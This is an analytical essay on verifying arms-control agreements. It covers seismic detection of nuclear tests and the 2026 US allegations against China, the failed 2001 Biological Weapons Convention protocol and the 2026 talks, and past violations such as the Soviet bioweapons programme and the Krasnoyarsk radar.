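The CTBTO reports that the network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The first yielded less than a kiloton, while most estimates of the sixth exceed 100 kilotons. The first is the most informative because it was smaller than the explosions the network's planners had aimed to detect, and many stations were still missing. The National Research Council's committee wrote that analysts readily detected, located and identified both that test and the second, in May 2009.

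The evidence that the explosions were nuclear was less dependable. North Korea seems to have kept the radioactive products of the 2009 test underground, and the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* examines how it might have done so. Nobody seriously doubted that the test was nuclear, because North Korea had announced it. If a state denied a similar test, the seismic record would be strong evidence of an explosion, but the state could still claim that it had used conventional explosives.

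North Korea's tests were also easy to detect because it used a known test site, in a region where seismic waves travel well, and wanted the world to notice. India's announcement of two sub-kiloton tests on 13 May 1998 shows the network's limits better. Stations that had recorded a large Indian explosion two days earlier recorded nothing that day, so any signal was at least 500 times smaller. The stations could not show whether the tests were very small or did not happen.

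### Muffled explosions

Kyl's best technical argument was that decoupling, or testing in a large cavity, could make an explosion look 70 times smaller. The United States achieved that reduction in 1966 with a 380-ton device. When the Soviet Union tried decoupling with eight to ten kilotons in 1976, the reduction was only about 15-fold, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the test. Reduced 15-fold, a ten-kiloton explosion would look like one of about 670 tons, which is above every threshold in the table. Even reduced 70-fold, it would look like 143 tons, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detection in much of Russia and China, though not in Iran. But a decoupled one-kiloton test could look like 14 tons and would probably escape detection.

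The 2002 panel concluded that a state could not reliably hide a muffled test larger than one or two kilotons. If muffling weakened the seismic signal by a factor of 70, a seven-kiloton test would register at the 100-ton detection threshold, but the panel thought hiding a test that large was implausible. A cheater would have to dig the cavity in secret, contain the radioactive gas, keep everyone involved quiet and evade American sensors as well as the international ones. These are good reasons for the lower limit, but it remains a judgment because nobody had practical experience of muffling a nuclear explosion in hard rock.

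According to a National Academies summary of the 2012 study, a state testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep the explosion below one kiloton, even with perfect muffling, to hold the network's chance of detecting it to 10 per cent or less. The 2002 panel noted that developing a weapon would often take several tests. If each of three tests had an independent 10 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 27 per cent.

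The improvement did not satisfy the treaty's critics. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* used the 2012 study to argue that even the completed network would miss explosions below a certain yield. This counts against the treaty only if explosions that small matter.

### The allegations against Russia and China

US officials have alleged violations in this range. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva of an earlier US assessment that Russia had broken its testing moratorium with "supercritical" tests, which start a self-sustaining chain reaction (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He gave no dates or yields.

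Outsiders have almost no means of checking that charge. By combining data from several stations, the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR can lower its detection threshold at Russia's Arctic test site to below ten tons on quiet days. But Kyl compared the smallest hydronuclear tests to four pounds of explosive, and ten tons is about 5,000 times that amount.

The allegation against China was more specific. In August 2019 the State Department had reported that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but had not concluded that China had broken the treaty. DiNanno now said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide them. He said one test took place on 22 June 2020 but did not give its yield.

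The CTBTO replied the same day that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, used the reply to rebut the charge, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The reply could not disprove the charge, because a test with a yield far below 500 tonnes might have gone undetected.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 GMT and the magnitude as about 2.75. Daily Sabah reported that he saw very little possibility that the event was anything but an explosion, and that he said the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blasts. The CTBTO then disclosed that it had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) names the recording station as PS23, in Kazakhstan. The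 CTBTO said both events were too small for it to assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Independent seismologists at NORSAR were no more certain, and said that they could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Liang reports that NORSAR found a signal from the Lop Nor region at 9:18, with compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. Both explosions and earthquakes can produce that pattern, and they are especially hard to tell apart when only one good station has recorded the signal.

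Kitov searched three days of the network's data for signals resembling those of known events in the region. He found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the routine bulletin listed only one. Most occurred at hours that suggested mining or other industrial work, and he did not identify any as a nuclear test. His list came from an automatic search and analysts had not yet reviewed it, but it still shows how much ordinary activity a small test could resemble.

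The magnitude also cannot show whether the event was a nuclear explosion. By the 2012 formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 20 tons. Liang cites the 2012 study's estimate that muffling in hard rock like that at Lop Nor would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A muffled explosion of 400 to 800 tons, which would fit the US account, could therefore produce the same signal, but so could an event that was not a nuclear explosion. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether Washington had further intelligence (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). As of 17 February no other government had confirmed the charge, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

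### What a small test is worth

Small violations can escape detection by the network, but their military value depends heavily on yield. According to Liang's summary of the 2012 study, a test barely large enough to start a chain reaction helps mainly with warhead safety, computer models of weapons and some simple designs. Explosions of up to 100 tons could help a state develop low-yield fission weapons. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a state could improve its implosion designs and prove that a compact warhead works.

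One analyst told NPR that China might want muffled tests of several hundred tons to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war or warheads for hypersonic missiles. But the 2012 committee thought that uncertainty about how well the muffling would work posed a difficult technical problem for the tester.

It is harder to say whether such gains would alter the military balance. The National Research Council observed in 2012 that Russia and China had modernised their arsenals under a testing moratorium, which suggests they could do much without nuclear explosions. A critic who believes the US allegations could answer that secret tests helped. But the change DiNanno described at greatest length was China's progress towards more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, along with three new missile fields that had already made front-page news. A few low-yield tests might improve some of those warheads but would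 not explain the growth in their number.

China has conducted 45 known tests. It would gain more from testing openly than in secret, because without any restraint it could test at full yield and measure the results properly. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China called the 2020 allegation a pretext for resuming US tests.

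### The missing inspections

The monitoring sensors have been working for years, but inspectors cannot visit China's test site at Lop Nor because the test-ban treaty is not in force. The treaty still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

The National Research Council's committee judged American national sensors superior to the international network but warned that secrecy limits their use in diplomacy. In the 2020 case, an inspection could have produced evidence that other governments could examine for themselves. Near the site of an underground test, inspectors would look for radioactive xenon and for argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days and might, under some conditions, seep out for more than 300 days. By the time DiNanno spoke, 2,055 days had passed, or almost 59 half-lives of argon-37, so inspectors arriving then would have had to look for more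 lasting signs, such as a tunnel leading to a radioactive chamber.

Even with the treaty in force, Washington might not have obtained a useful inspection. It would have needed 30 votes on the Executive Council with a very weak signal as evidence, and China could have closed part of the area to inspectors. The treaty also limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, so Washington would have had to choose between them or find better data.

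## The failed verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but does not provide for inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because American officials thought no such system could verify compliance.

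### A ban that depends on intent

The convention allows a laboratory to grow anthrax bacteria for a vaccine but not for a weapon, so judging compliance largely means judging purpose. James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador who had worked on the convention, testified that in 1970 and 1971 its American negotiators had thought verification impossible (House Committee on Government Reform, *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols*, 2002). Inspectors would also have had no declared weapons to count, because the United States had already renounced its own and no other government admitted to having any (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001).

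A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused member may have a veto. In 1986 and 1991 the members also agreed to exchange information about laboratories and biodefence programmes, but many governments reported patchily or not at all.

Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, recalls in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the first Bush administration blocked formal talks in 1991 because it believed no international system could verify the convention. The Clinton administration shared this doubt but concluded that a protocol could still deter violations by making biological work more open. The United States therefore entered the talks without expecting them to produce what it considered verification.

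A special conference in September 1994 had given the negotiators a mandate with several aims. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, Russia wanted definitions of the convention's terms, and developing countries wanted more trade and scientific cooperation. About 55 states took part, and every decision required consensus. On 30 March 2001, after years of work on a text full of bracketed alternatives, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a complete draft of his own.

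### What inspectors could learn from a dual-use plant

Tóth's draft required each state to declare its main biodefence activities, its high-containment laboratories, its work with listed microbes and toxins, and some of its production plants. Declared sites could be selected at random for "transparency visits". If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, a clarification visit might follow. The most serious measure was a challenge investigation of a suspect facility or a suspicious outbreak of disease.

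| Measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Which sites do the most relevant work, and its stated purpose | Exempt sites and those a state concealed |
| Transparency visits | Whether a plant's equipment and capacity fit that purpose | Work the host had hidden or removed |
| Clarification visits | Why a declaration had gaps, or whether it left out a site | The answer, if the host refused access |
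| Facility investigations | Signs of prohibited work at a suspect site | Evidence the host removed before inspectors arrived |
| Outbreak investigations | Whether an illness came from a weapon or an accident at a weapons site | Programmes that had released nothing |

Up to four inspectors would have made each transparency visit, which could have lasted no more than two days, and no country would have received more than seven visits a year. The host would have decided what the inspectors saw, and they could not have taken samples. Rosenberg explains in *Allergic Reaction* that inspectors would have looked at a plant's capabilities, not its exact activities. If a vaccine maker had far more fermenters than its sales could justify, for example, experienced inspectors would have known what to ask. UN inspectors in Iraq had been good at spotting such inconsistencies, although they found it harder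 to prove a violation.

Pearson and colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit about 90 of them, or 3.6 per cent, each year. If each year's selection were independent, a given site would have a 31 per cent chance of receiving at least one visit in ten years. Even if every visit exposed cheating, by the deterrence condition random visits alone would deter only a state that stood to lose about 27 times as much as it could gain.

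Supporters expected the visits to work mainly by pushing weapons work out of declared plants. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who thought a state seeking biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, which would also give it an excuse to buy the equipment. If the state had to declare the plant, it would move the work to a secret site rather than risk a visit. Anyone who discovered that site would have good reason to be suspicious.

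Edward Lacey, a senior official in the State Department's verification bureau, told the House hearing that a violator could avoid the visits by working at an undeclared site. MacEachin predicted this too, but the two differed on how much difficulty it would cause the violator. That probably depends on the size of the programme. A large one would be hard to run without commercial cover, but Ward writes that equipment in a single room could produce enough for a devastating attack.

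### Mahley's statement of 25 July 2001

Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, announced the rejection on the third day of the final session. He said that the draft "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance", would not raise confidence in compliance, and would do little to deter states seeking biological weapons. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001) reprints his speech in full.

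Mahley argued that the inspectors would mostly look in the wrong places. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites. Countries would declare an almost random selection of such sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, which he called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also take place in the countries where biological industry was concentrated, which were the least likely to be developing weapons.

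Mahley said that the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. It therefore could not accept the protocol text "even with changes". In Coe and Vaynman's model, deterrence sometimes requires more inspection than a state can safely allow. Mahley made the stronger claim that no amount of inspection would be enough.

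Mahley also said that inspections would endanger secrets. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any participant had described. If the protocol exempted many biodefence sites from declaration, a violator could hide weapons work in them, but if it covered them all, it would expose sensitive American research. Companies were worried too, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment may show how it keeps costs down. A company could use the draft's safeguards to withhold such details, but a hostile government or a competitor might then present its caution as a sign of guilt.

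Some of Mahley's objections had nothing to do with detection. He said parts of the text failed to meet conditions that the Senate would require for ratification. He said he could not predict that the United States would join even if it thought the protocol would work. He also attacked other delegations for trying to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

### Deterrence without certain detection

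Shortly before the speech, Rosenberg accused American officials of judging the protocol by a standard it was never meant to meet. In American usage, a treaty was verifiable only if the United States could detect a violation with high confidence before it became a militarily significant threat. The protocol was supposed to raise suspicions or remove them, so that intelligence agencies could concentrate on the right sites.

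Mahley had said much the same in September 2000. He told Congress that the United States had never judged that the protocol would make the convention effectively verifiable. It wanted greater openness, which could "complicate the efforts of countries to cheat". He was also confident that American negotiators could find ways to protect secrets. Ten months later he had lost that confidence and no longer thought the protocol would do much to deter cheating. Lacey conceded that challenge inspections could help to deter cheating, but he told the House committee that he was judging only verifiability and that any other benefits were outside his responsibilities.

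The American definition resembled Nitze's formula for the INF Treaty, under which a few hidden missiles were tolerable because they would not change the military balance. But Lacey said that a militarily significant stock of biological weapons would weigh pounds, whereas a comparable chemical stock would weigh many tons. A rule that allows only militarily insignificant violations therefore requires nearly airtight verification when applied to biological weapons. Brown's double bind also fails, because a violation small enough to hide could still bring a large gain. The critics were right that no protocol could meet the standard, but this was largely because of the weapons, not because American officials had invented a harsher test to defeat this draft.

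Leonard accepted that even an intrusive protocol would not give high confidence of catching cheaters. But he asked the House Committee on Government Reform to consider it as a government thinking about a secret programme would. That government, he said, could not rule out a defector with evidence, and would probably overestimate what American intelligence could see. Even a protocol that Washington considered weak would therefore be a substantial deterrent, while a convention with no verification was "a kind of open invitation".

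But Leonard also expected a government with a secret programme to stay out of the protocol, and so did Pearson and colleagues. Inspectors would then mainly visit compliant states. Staying out might arouse suspicion, but a state might also refuse to join to protect legitimate secrets, as the United States did.

Pearson and colleagues argued that Washington should have compared the protocol with having only the convention. Under the protocol, a government with doubts about another member could have examined mandatory declarations, asked for a clarification visit and, as a last resort, sought an investigation. Without the protocol, it had only its own intelligence, press reports and whatever the other member chose to disclose. This is the right comparison, and it favours the protocol if the visits do little harm, but Mahley claimed the harm would outweigh the benefit.

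Practice visits provided some evidence about the risk to secrets. Pearson and colleagues list 11 between 1996 and 2000, in countries including Britain, Germany and Iran. Most were to vaccine, pharmaceutical or other industrial sites, and two were to biodefence facilities, in Spain and Australia. Rosenberg counts 12 and says the conclusion each time was that hosts could protect confidential information and that visits would strengthen confidence in compliance. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because the hosts had volunteered and the visits could not show how well inspectors would do against a government trying to hide a weapons programme.

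The United States reported no trials of its own. Mahley told the House hearing that American drug companies did not want their competitors to learn from the published results. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration already made about 22,000 inspections a year, compared with the protocol's maximum of seven visits. Seven more would have added little to the industry's workload, although the inspectors would have worked for an international body instead of the US government.

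The United States also caused some of the weaknesses it complained about. Rosenberg reports that American negotiators limited the declaration of biodefence sites, kept inspectors from taking samples during visits and gave hosts control over access. They also weakened the stated purpose of random visits from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent. Citing these weaknesses without mentioning their origin was misleading. But the two complaints were compatible, because a government determined to reveal very little could secure a protocol that protected most of its secrets and then find the remaining verification too weak to justify any risk.

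### Ward's case that the talks were already failing

Mahley's speech ended the negotiations, but Ward argues they would have failed anyway. In his account, several governments were using the talks to weaken the convention, and the consensus rule let them block any text that did not give them what they wanted.

He was most worried about Russia, which Washington suspected of continuing part of the Soviet weapons programme. Russia wanted to define the convention's terms and set the quantities of microbes a state could hold without suspicion. Ward thought this would protect weapons work that stayed below the limits. A Canadian delegate asked, with some irony, whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, whom Lacey and Leonard considered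 important sources.

Iran, India, Pakistan and China led the campaign against export controls. They wanted suppliers to approve a sale whenever the buyer's government promised peaceful use. If a supplier refused, a panel of experts could have overruled it by majority vote. To defend its refusal, the supplier might have had to disclose secret intelligence about the buyer. The proposal would also have abolished the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons.

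Tóth left nearly all of this out of his draft. Rosenberg notes that the draft's article on exports offered guidelines and let each government decide how to apply them. Pearson and colleagues add that the article required states to review their controls on transfers and strengthen them where necessary. On this subject, Mahley was therefore attacking other delegations' demands rather than the draft's contents.

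Ward argued that the draft could not win consensus because of these omissions. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called on negotiators to return to the old bracketed text. Iran said there would be no protocol unless the dispute over transfers was resolved. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. Ward concluded that Western governments would have had to accept a harmful protocol or walk away.

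By July several of these governments seemed more flexible. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, reports that Brazil spoke for 35 countries that considered Tóth's text a basis for finishing the work. Iran was ready to discuss it, and India said that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes within its general framework. In all, about 50 countries, nearly all the participants, accepted the text as a basis for concluding the talks.

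This is evidence against Ward's claim that failure was inevitable, but it is not decisive. Some delegates suspected that governments were praising the draft because they expected Washington to block it. Governments could accept the text as a basis for talks without committing to its terms, and Tóth still listed six areas that needed work, including definitions, investigations and transfers. Even Australia, which disagreed with Mahley about the risk to secrets, told the meeting that the outcome depended on much more than the American position.

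Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States, which had the world's largest biotechnology industry. They tried to write a final report instead but failed, largely because Cuba and Iran wanted it to mention the American rejection and the United States would not allow it. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* records a similar dispute in Washington. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

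Ward and Rosenberg disagree about almost everything else, but both say that officials in Washington were too divided during the Clinton years to lead the negotiations. Those divisions kept Western governments from presenting a common position to Russia and Iran. American doubts may therefore have damaged the talks well before July 2001. Ward shows that a useful protocol was far from certain, but the United States withdrew before anyone could find out whether the other governments would compromise.

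### Verification and the fissile material treaty

The United States was sometimes willing to support a treaty that it considered unverifiable. In 2004 the George W. Bush administration concluded that nobody could effectively verify a proposed treaty ending the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. It still supported the treaty, and in 2006 it proposed a draft without international verification, under which each party would have relied on its own intelligence.

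If a ban is worthless unless governments can verify it, the American draft of 2006 was worthless too. The administration could answer that it had been consistent, supporting bans but opposing inspections that would reveal too little to justify them. Mahley had likewise reaffirmed American support for the Biological Weapons Convention while rejecting the protocol. On this view, an unverified ban is still worth supporting because it establishes a rule and gives other governments grounds to act when intelligence reveals a violation.

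That position is coherent but very different from Kyl's 1999 argument that ratifying an unverifiable treaty would be irresponsible. It also changes what the 2001 case shows about demands for strict verification. Because the United States was already bound to have no biological weapons, the rejection left governments without additional evidence about whether others were keeping an existing limit, rather than preventing a new one.

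### From 2022 to the talks of 2026

The convention's members made little progress on verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with a mandate that covers "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations (2026). Like the negotiators of the 1990s, the group decides by consensus.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with a verification system based on artificial intelligence. Software might help analysts compare declarations with scientific papers, purchases and disease reports. But it would need reliable data, and the convention still has no mandatory inspections to check what governments report. Lacey's objection would also remain, because software cannot supply information that nobody has collected. He thought that a small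 secret programme would leave few outward signs, and that governments would usually need information from people who knew its location and purpose.

When the working group met in August 2026, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft report's passages on verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports, describes no American proposal at the session for an AI-based system. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to all members. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed on almost all the verification topics that a proposed new working group would discuss. Adopting the whole report would start further talks on verification but would not give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory.

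Delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the report's text by then, but the group may be further from success than this figure suggests. Agreement on individual paragraphs does not bind them if the whole report fails. The chairman had also postponed some of the hardest issues, including how far the new bodies should work by consensus. Exporting and importing countries were still arguing about controls on transfers, as they had in 2001, although they settled one paragraph by recalling what earlier conferences had agreed.

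Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States also opposed several passages that had wide support. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". According to CBW Events, the group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before its mandate expires.

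## How weakly verified agreements have been kept and broken

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale long before negotiations began on a protocol to strengthen it. It joined the convention while expanding its biological weapons programme, and hid most of the programme until a scientist defected. This case gives the strongest support to those who distrust weakly verified agreements. But states have largely kept some agreements with just as little verification, and some violations continued for years after other governments knew of them.

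| Agreement | Verification provided | Violation | How others learned of it | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles Treaty, 1919 | Allied inspectors until 1927 | Secret training and weapons design, then open rearmament | Inspectors, the press and Germany's own announcement | A head start in rebuilding an army and air force |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Each party's own sensors | Leaks from underground tests; one suspected explosion | Air sampling; a satellite in 1979 | Little from the leaks |
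| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Satellites and a joint commission | Krasnoyarsk radar | A US satellite in July 1983 | Almost nothing |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Soviet weapons programme | Mainly a defector in October 1989 | A large arsenal of uncertain purpose |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991–92 | None | Disputed Russian shortfall | US assessments | Unclear |
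| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | None of its own | None known | – | – |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Britain's original proposal for the convention banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary by Leitenberg, who co-wrote the standard history. Moscow opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, and then accepted one only without inspections. At the end of that year, a few months before signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme.

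The programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that it had about 65,000 staff. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if Moscow expected a major war. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose plants also made medical and veterinary products. Few employees knew its full purpose. Only 30 of one institute's 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive, according to a presentation published by CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

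The first strong evidence came from an accident in the city of Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in April and May 1979. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report that October (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring, which they had held for months without knowing what to look for, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and refused to let investigators visit.

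The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted that the military had caused the outbreak, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". He had some reason for caution, since investigators had failed to substantiate another US government charge, that Soviet allies had used toxins in Southeast Asia. Meselson changed his mind only after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility.

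Even this evidence did not prove a violation of the convention, which allows defensive research. Meselson estimated that the facility had released less than a gram of spores, an amount that defensive work might explain. American intelligence analysts thought it must have released pounds. Like the two observers in O'Neill's model, Meselson and the analysts began with different expectations, and a single ambiguous event did not bring them to the same conclusion.

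The scale of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 14 May 1990 Britain and the United States protested privately in Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet papers to show that senior officials discussed how to maintain the cover-up. Two and a half months after the protest, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

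Western leaders and officials had raised the programme with Gorbachev and Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times by July 1991. They avoided a public confrontation because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusations were true, and repeated the admission publicly that May. In September Russia promised to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators then demanded access to American laboratories in return and insisted on first settling detailed rules for the visits. By 1996 the effort had collapsed, and Russian officials later returned to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed.

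The three main military sites were still closed when Leitenberg wrote his summary, so nobody outside Russia could tell whether the programme had fully ended. If it had, Russia had no accepted way to prove it. This uncertainty had practical consequences. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the US government declined in April 2002 to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, which hampered an American programme to reduce the threat from Russia's old weapons complex.

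### What the Soviet violation cost the United States

Spring of the Heritage Foundation argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that the lack of effective verification had let the Soviet Union violate the convention "at will". The CISSM presentation concludes that a state can cheat successfully for 18 years if nobody verifies its compliance. Both are right about how long the secret lasted, but it is harder to show that the United States would have been safer without the convention.

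The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, so the Soviet Union did not use the treaty to trick it into disarming. The treaty did, however, take away its legal freedom to start again. Meselson's case for stopping did not depend on Soviet good behaviour. Cross (2021) recounts his view that a country with megaton nuclear weapons had no reason to pioneer a way of making war so cheap that almost anyone could use it. If the Soviet Union had attacked with disease, the United States could still have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

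Soviet biological weapons also had limited reach. Leitenberg found evidence of sprays and bombs for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The most likely targets were therefore NATO forces and countries in Europe. Historians have found no document that explains when Moscow intended to use the weapons. Because the programme was secret, the Soviet Union could not use it to deter an attack or extract concessions.

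The violation was still serious. In a European war, NATO might have faced weapons it had badly underestimated, with little time to prepare its defences. The convention failed Nitze's test of timely detection. The United States escaped most of the harm because no such war happened, and it could not have counted on that in 1972.

American deception may even have encouraged the Soviet programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to mislead Moscow about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 the false messages suggested that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Officials stopped the operation in mid-1971, after the White House and the CIA learned of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the messages may have reinforced an existing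 Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. But the surviving Central Committee papers never mention them, so Soviet leaders may not have needed the messages to justify their programme.

### Whether inspectors would have found it

Moscow had refused a treaty with inspections, so demanding them in 1971 would probably have produced no treaty that included the Soviet Union. The protocol of 2001 came too late to test. If the Soviet Union had accepted its measures earlier, it might have declared 45 weapons facilities under their civilian cover stories and received the maximum of seven random visits a year. Even if it had declared nothing else, inspectors would have reached each site only about once every six and a half years.

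Actual visits suggest that inspectors would have become suspicious but struggled to prove a violation. In January 1991 British and American experts entered parts of the Soviet complex for the first time. Their hosts lied about what the visitors were seeing, according to the CISSM presentation, but Hoffman reports that the visitors left with deeper suspicions of a massive weapons programme. Pasechnik had already told their governments what to look for, an advantage that inspectors choosing sites at random would have lacked.

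UN inspectors also forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, which it had worked hard to hide among ordinary laboratories and factories. Smithson considers this proof that biological inspections can work. Spring drew the opposite lesson, because years of intrusive inspections had still not produced a full account of Iraq's programme. The inspectors achieved an important part of their task, but they relied on powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and no government would accept such inspections voluntarily.

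The best evidence that inspection might have restrained the Soviet programme comes from the deliberations of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. In November 1986 it was already discussing the programme because the chemical weapons talks had raised the prospect of foreign visits. It set an 18-month timetable for destroying biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons with them. The military then obtained repeated extensions into 1990, and advanced research continued. Even the possibility of inspections gave Soviet leaders a reason to get rid of weapons, but the knowledge and factories needed to make new ones survived.

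An outbreak investigation would probably have helped more than the protocol's other measures. The case against the Sverdlovsk facility rested on autopsy samples, wind records and where the victims had lived and worked. Investigators with prompt access could have gathered much of this evidence in 1979. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so investigators had to reconstruct the evidence later. A government that destroys records might also have delayed the investigators, but refusing them after dozens of deaths would itself have looked suspicious.

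### Versailles and Krasnoyarsk: violations that other governments knew about

The Versailles Treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or submarines. Allied inspectors in Germany checked compliance, but Germany still trained pilots in the Soviet Union and had submarines designed through a company in the Netherlands. A British newspaper and a member of the German parliament exposed the military cooperation with Moscow in December 1926. The Allies withdrew their inspectors anyway in January 1927.

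In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription. Britain, France and Italy condemned the announcement, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 per cent of the size of its own, including submarines. The secret work had given Germany experienced officers and tested designs, which it could now use openly. Better inspection would have helped very little, because the governments that could have enforced the treaty had too little will to do so. In the deterrence condition, p was close to 1 by 1935, but L was close to zero.

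In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on a treaty while the law-abiding side keeps it, and they cite Versailles and Soviet conduct as precedents. The German case supports their concern about enforcement, but it is an awkward precedent for a negotiated agreement because the victors imposed limits on Germany that they did not accept themselves. Germany's resentment made its compliance less likely from the start.

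The response to the Krasnoyarsk radar was slower but more successful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border it faced. An American satellite photographed it in July 1983, after several years of construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, but in December 1986 a Soviet official admitted in an internal note, released by George Washington University, that it contradicted the treaty.

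In July 1988, the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, and it halted construction that October. A year later, Gorbachev dropped the conditions, and Shevardnadze called the radar an "open violation". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Washington had refused to conclude a strategic weapons treaty until Moscow took the radar down. Demolition began only in May 1990, nearly seven years after the radar's discovery.

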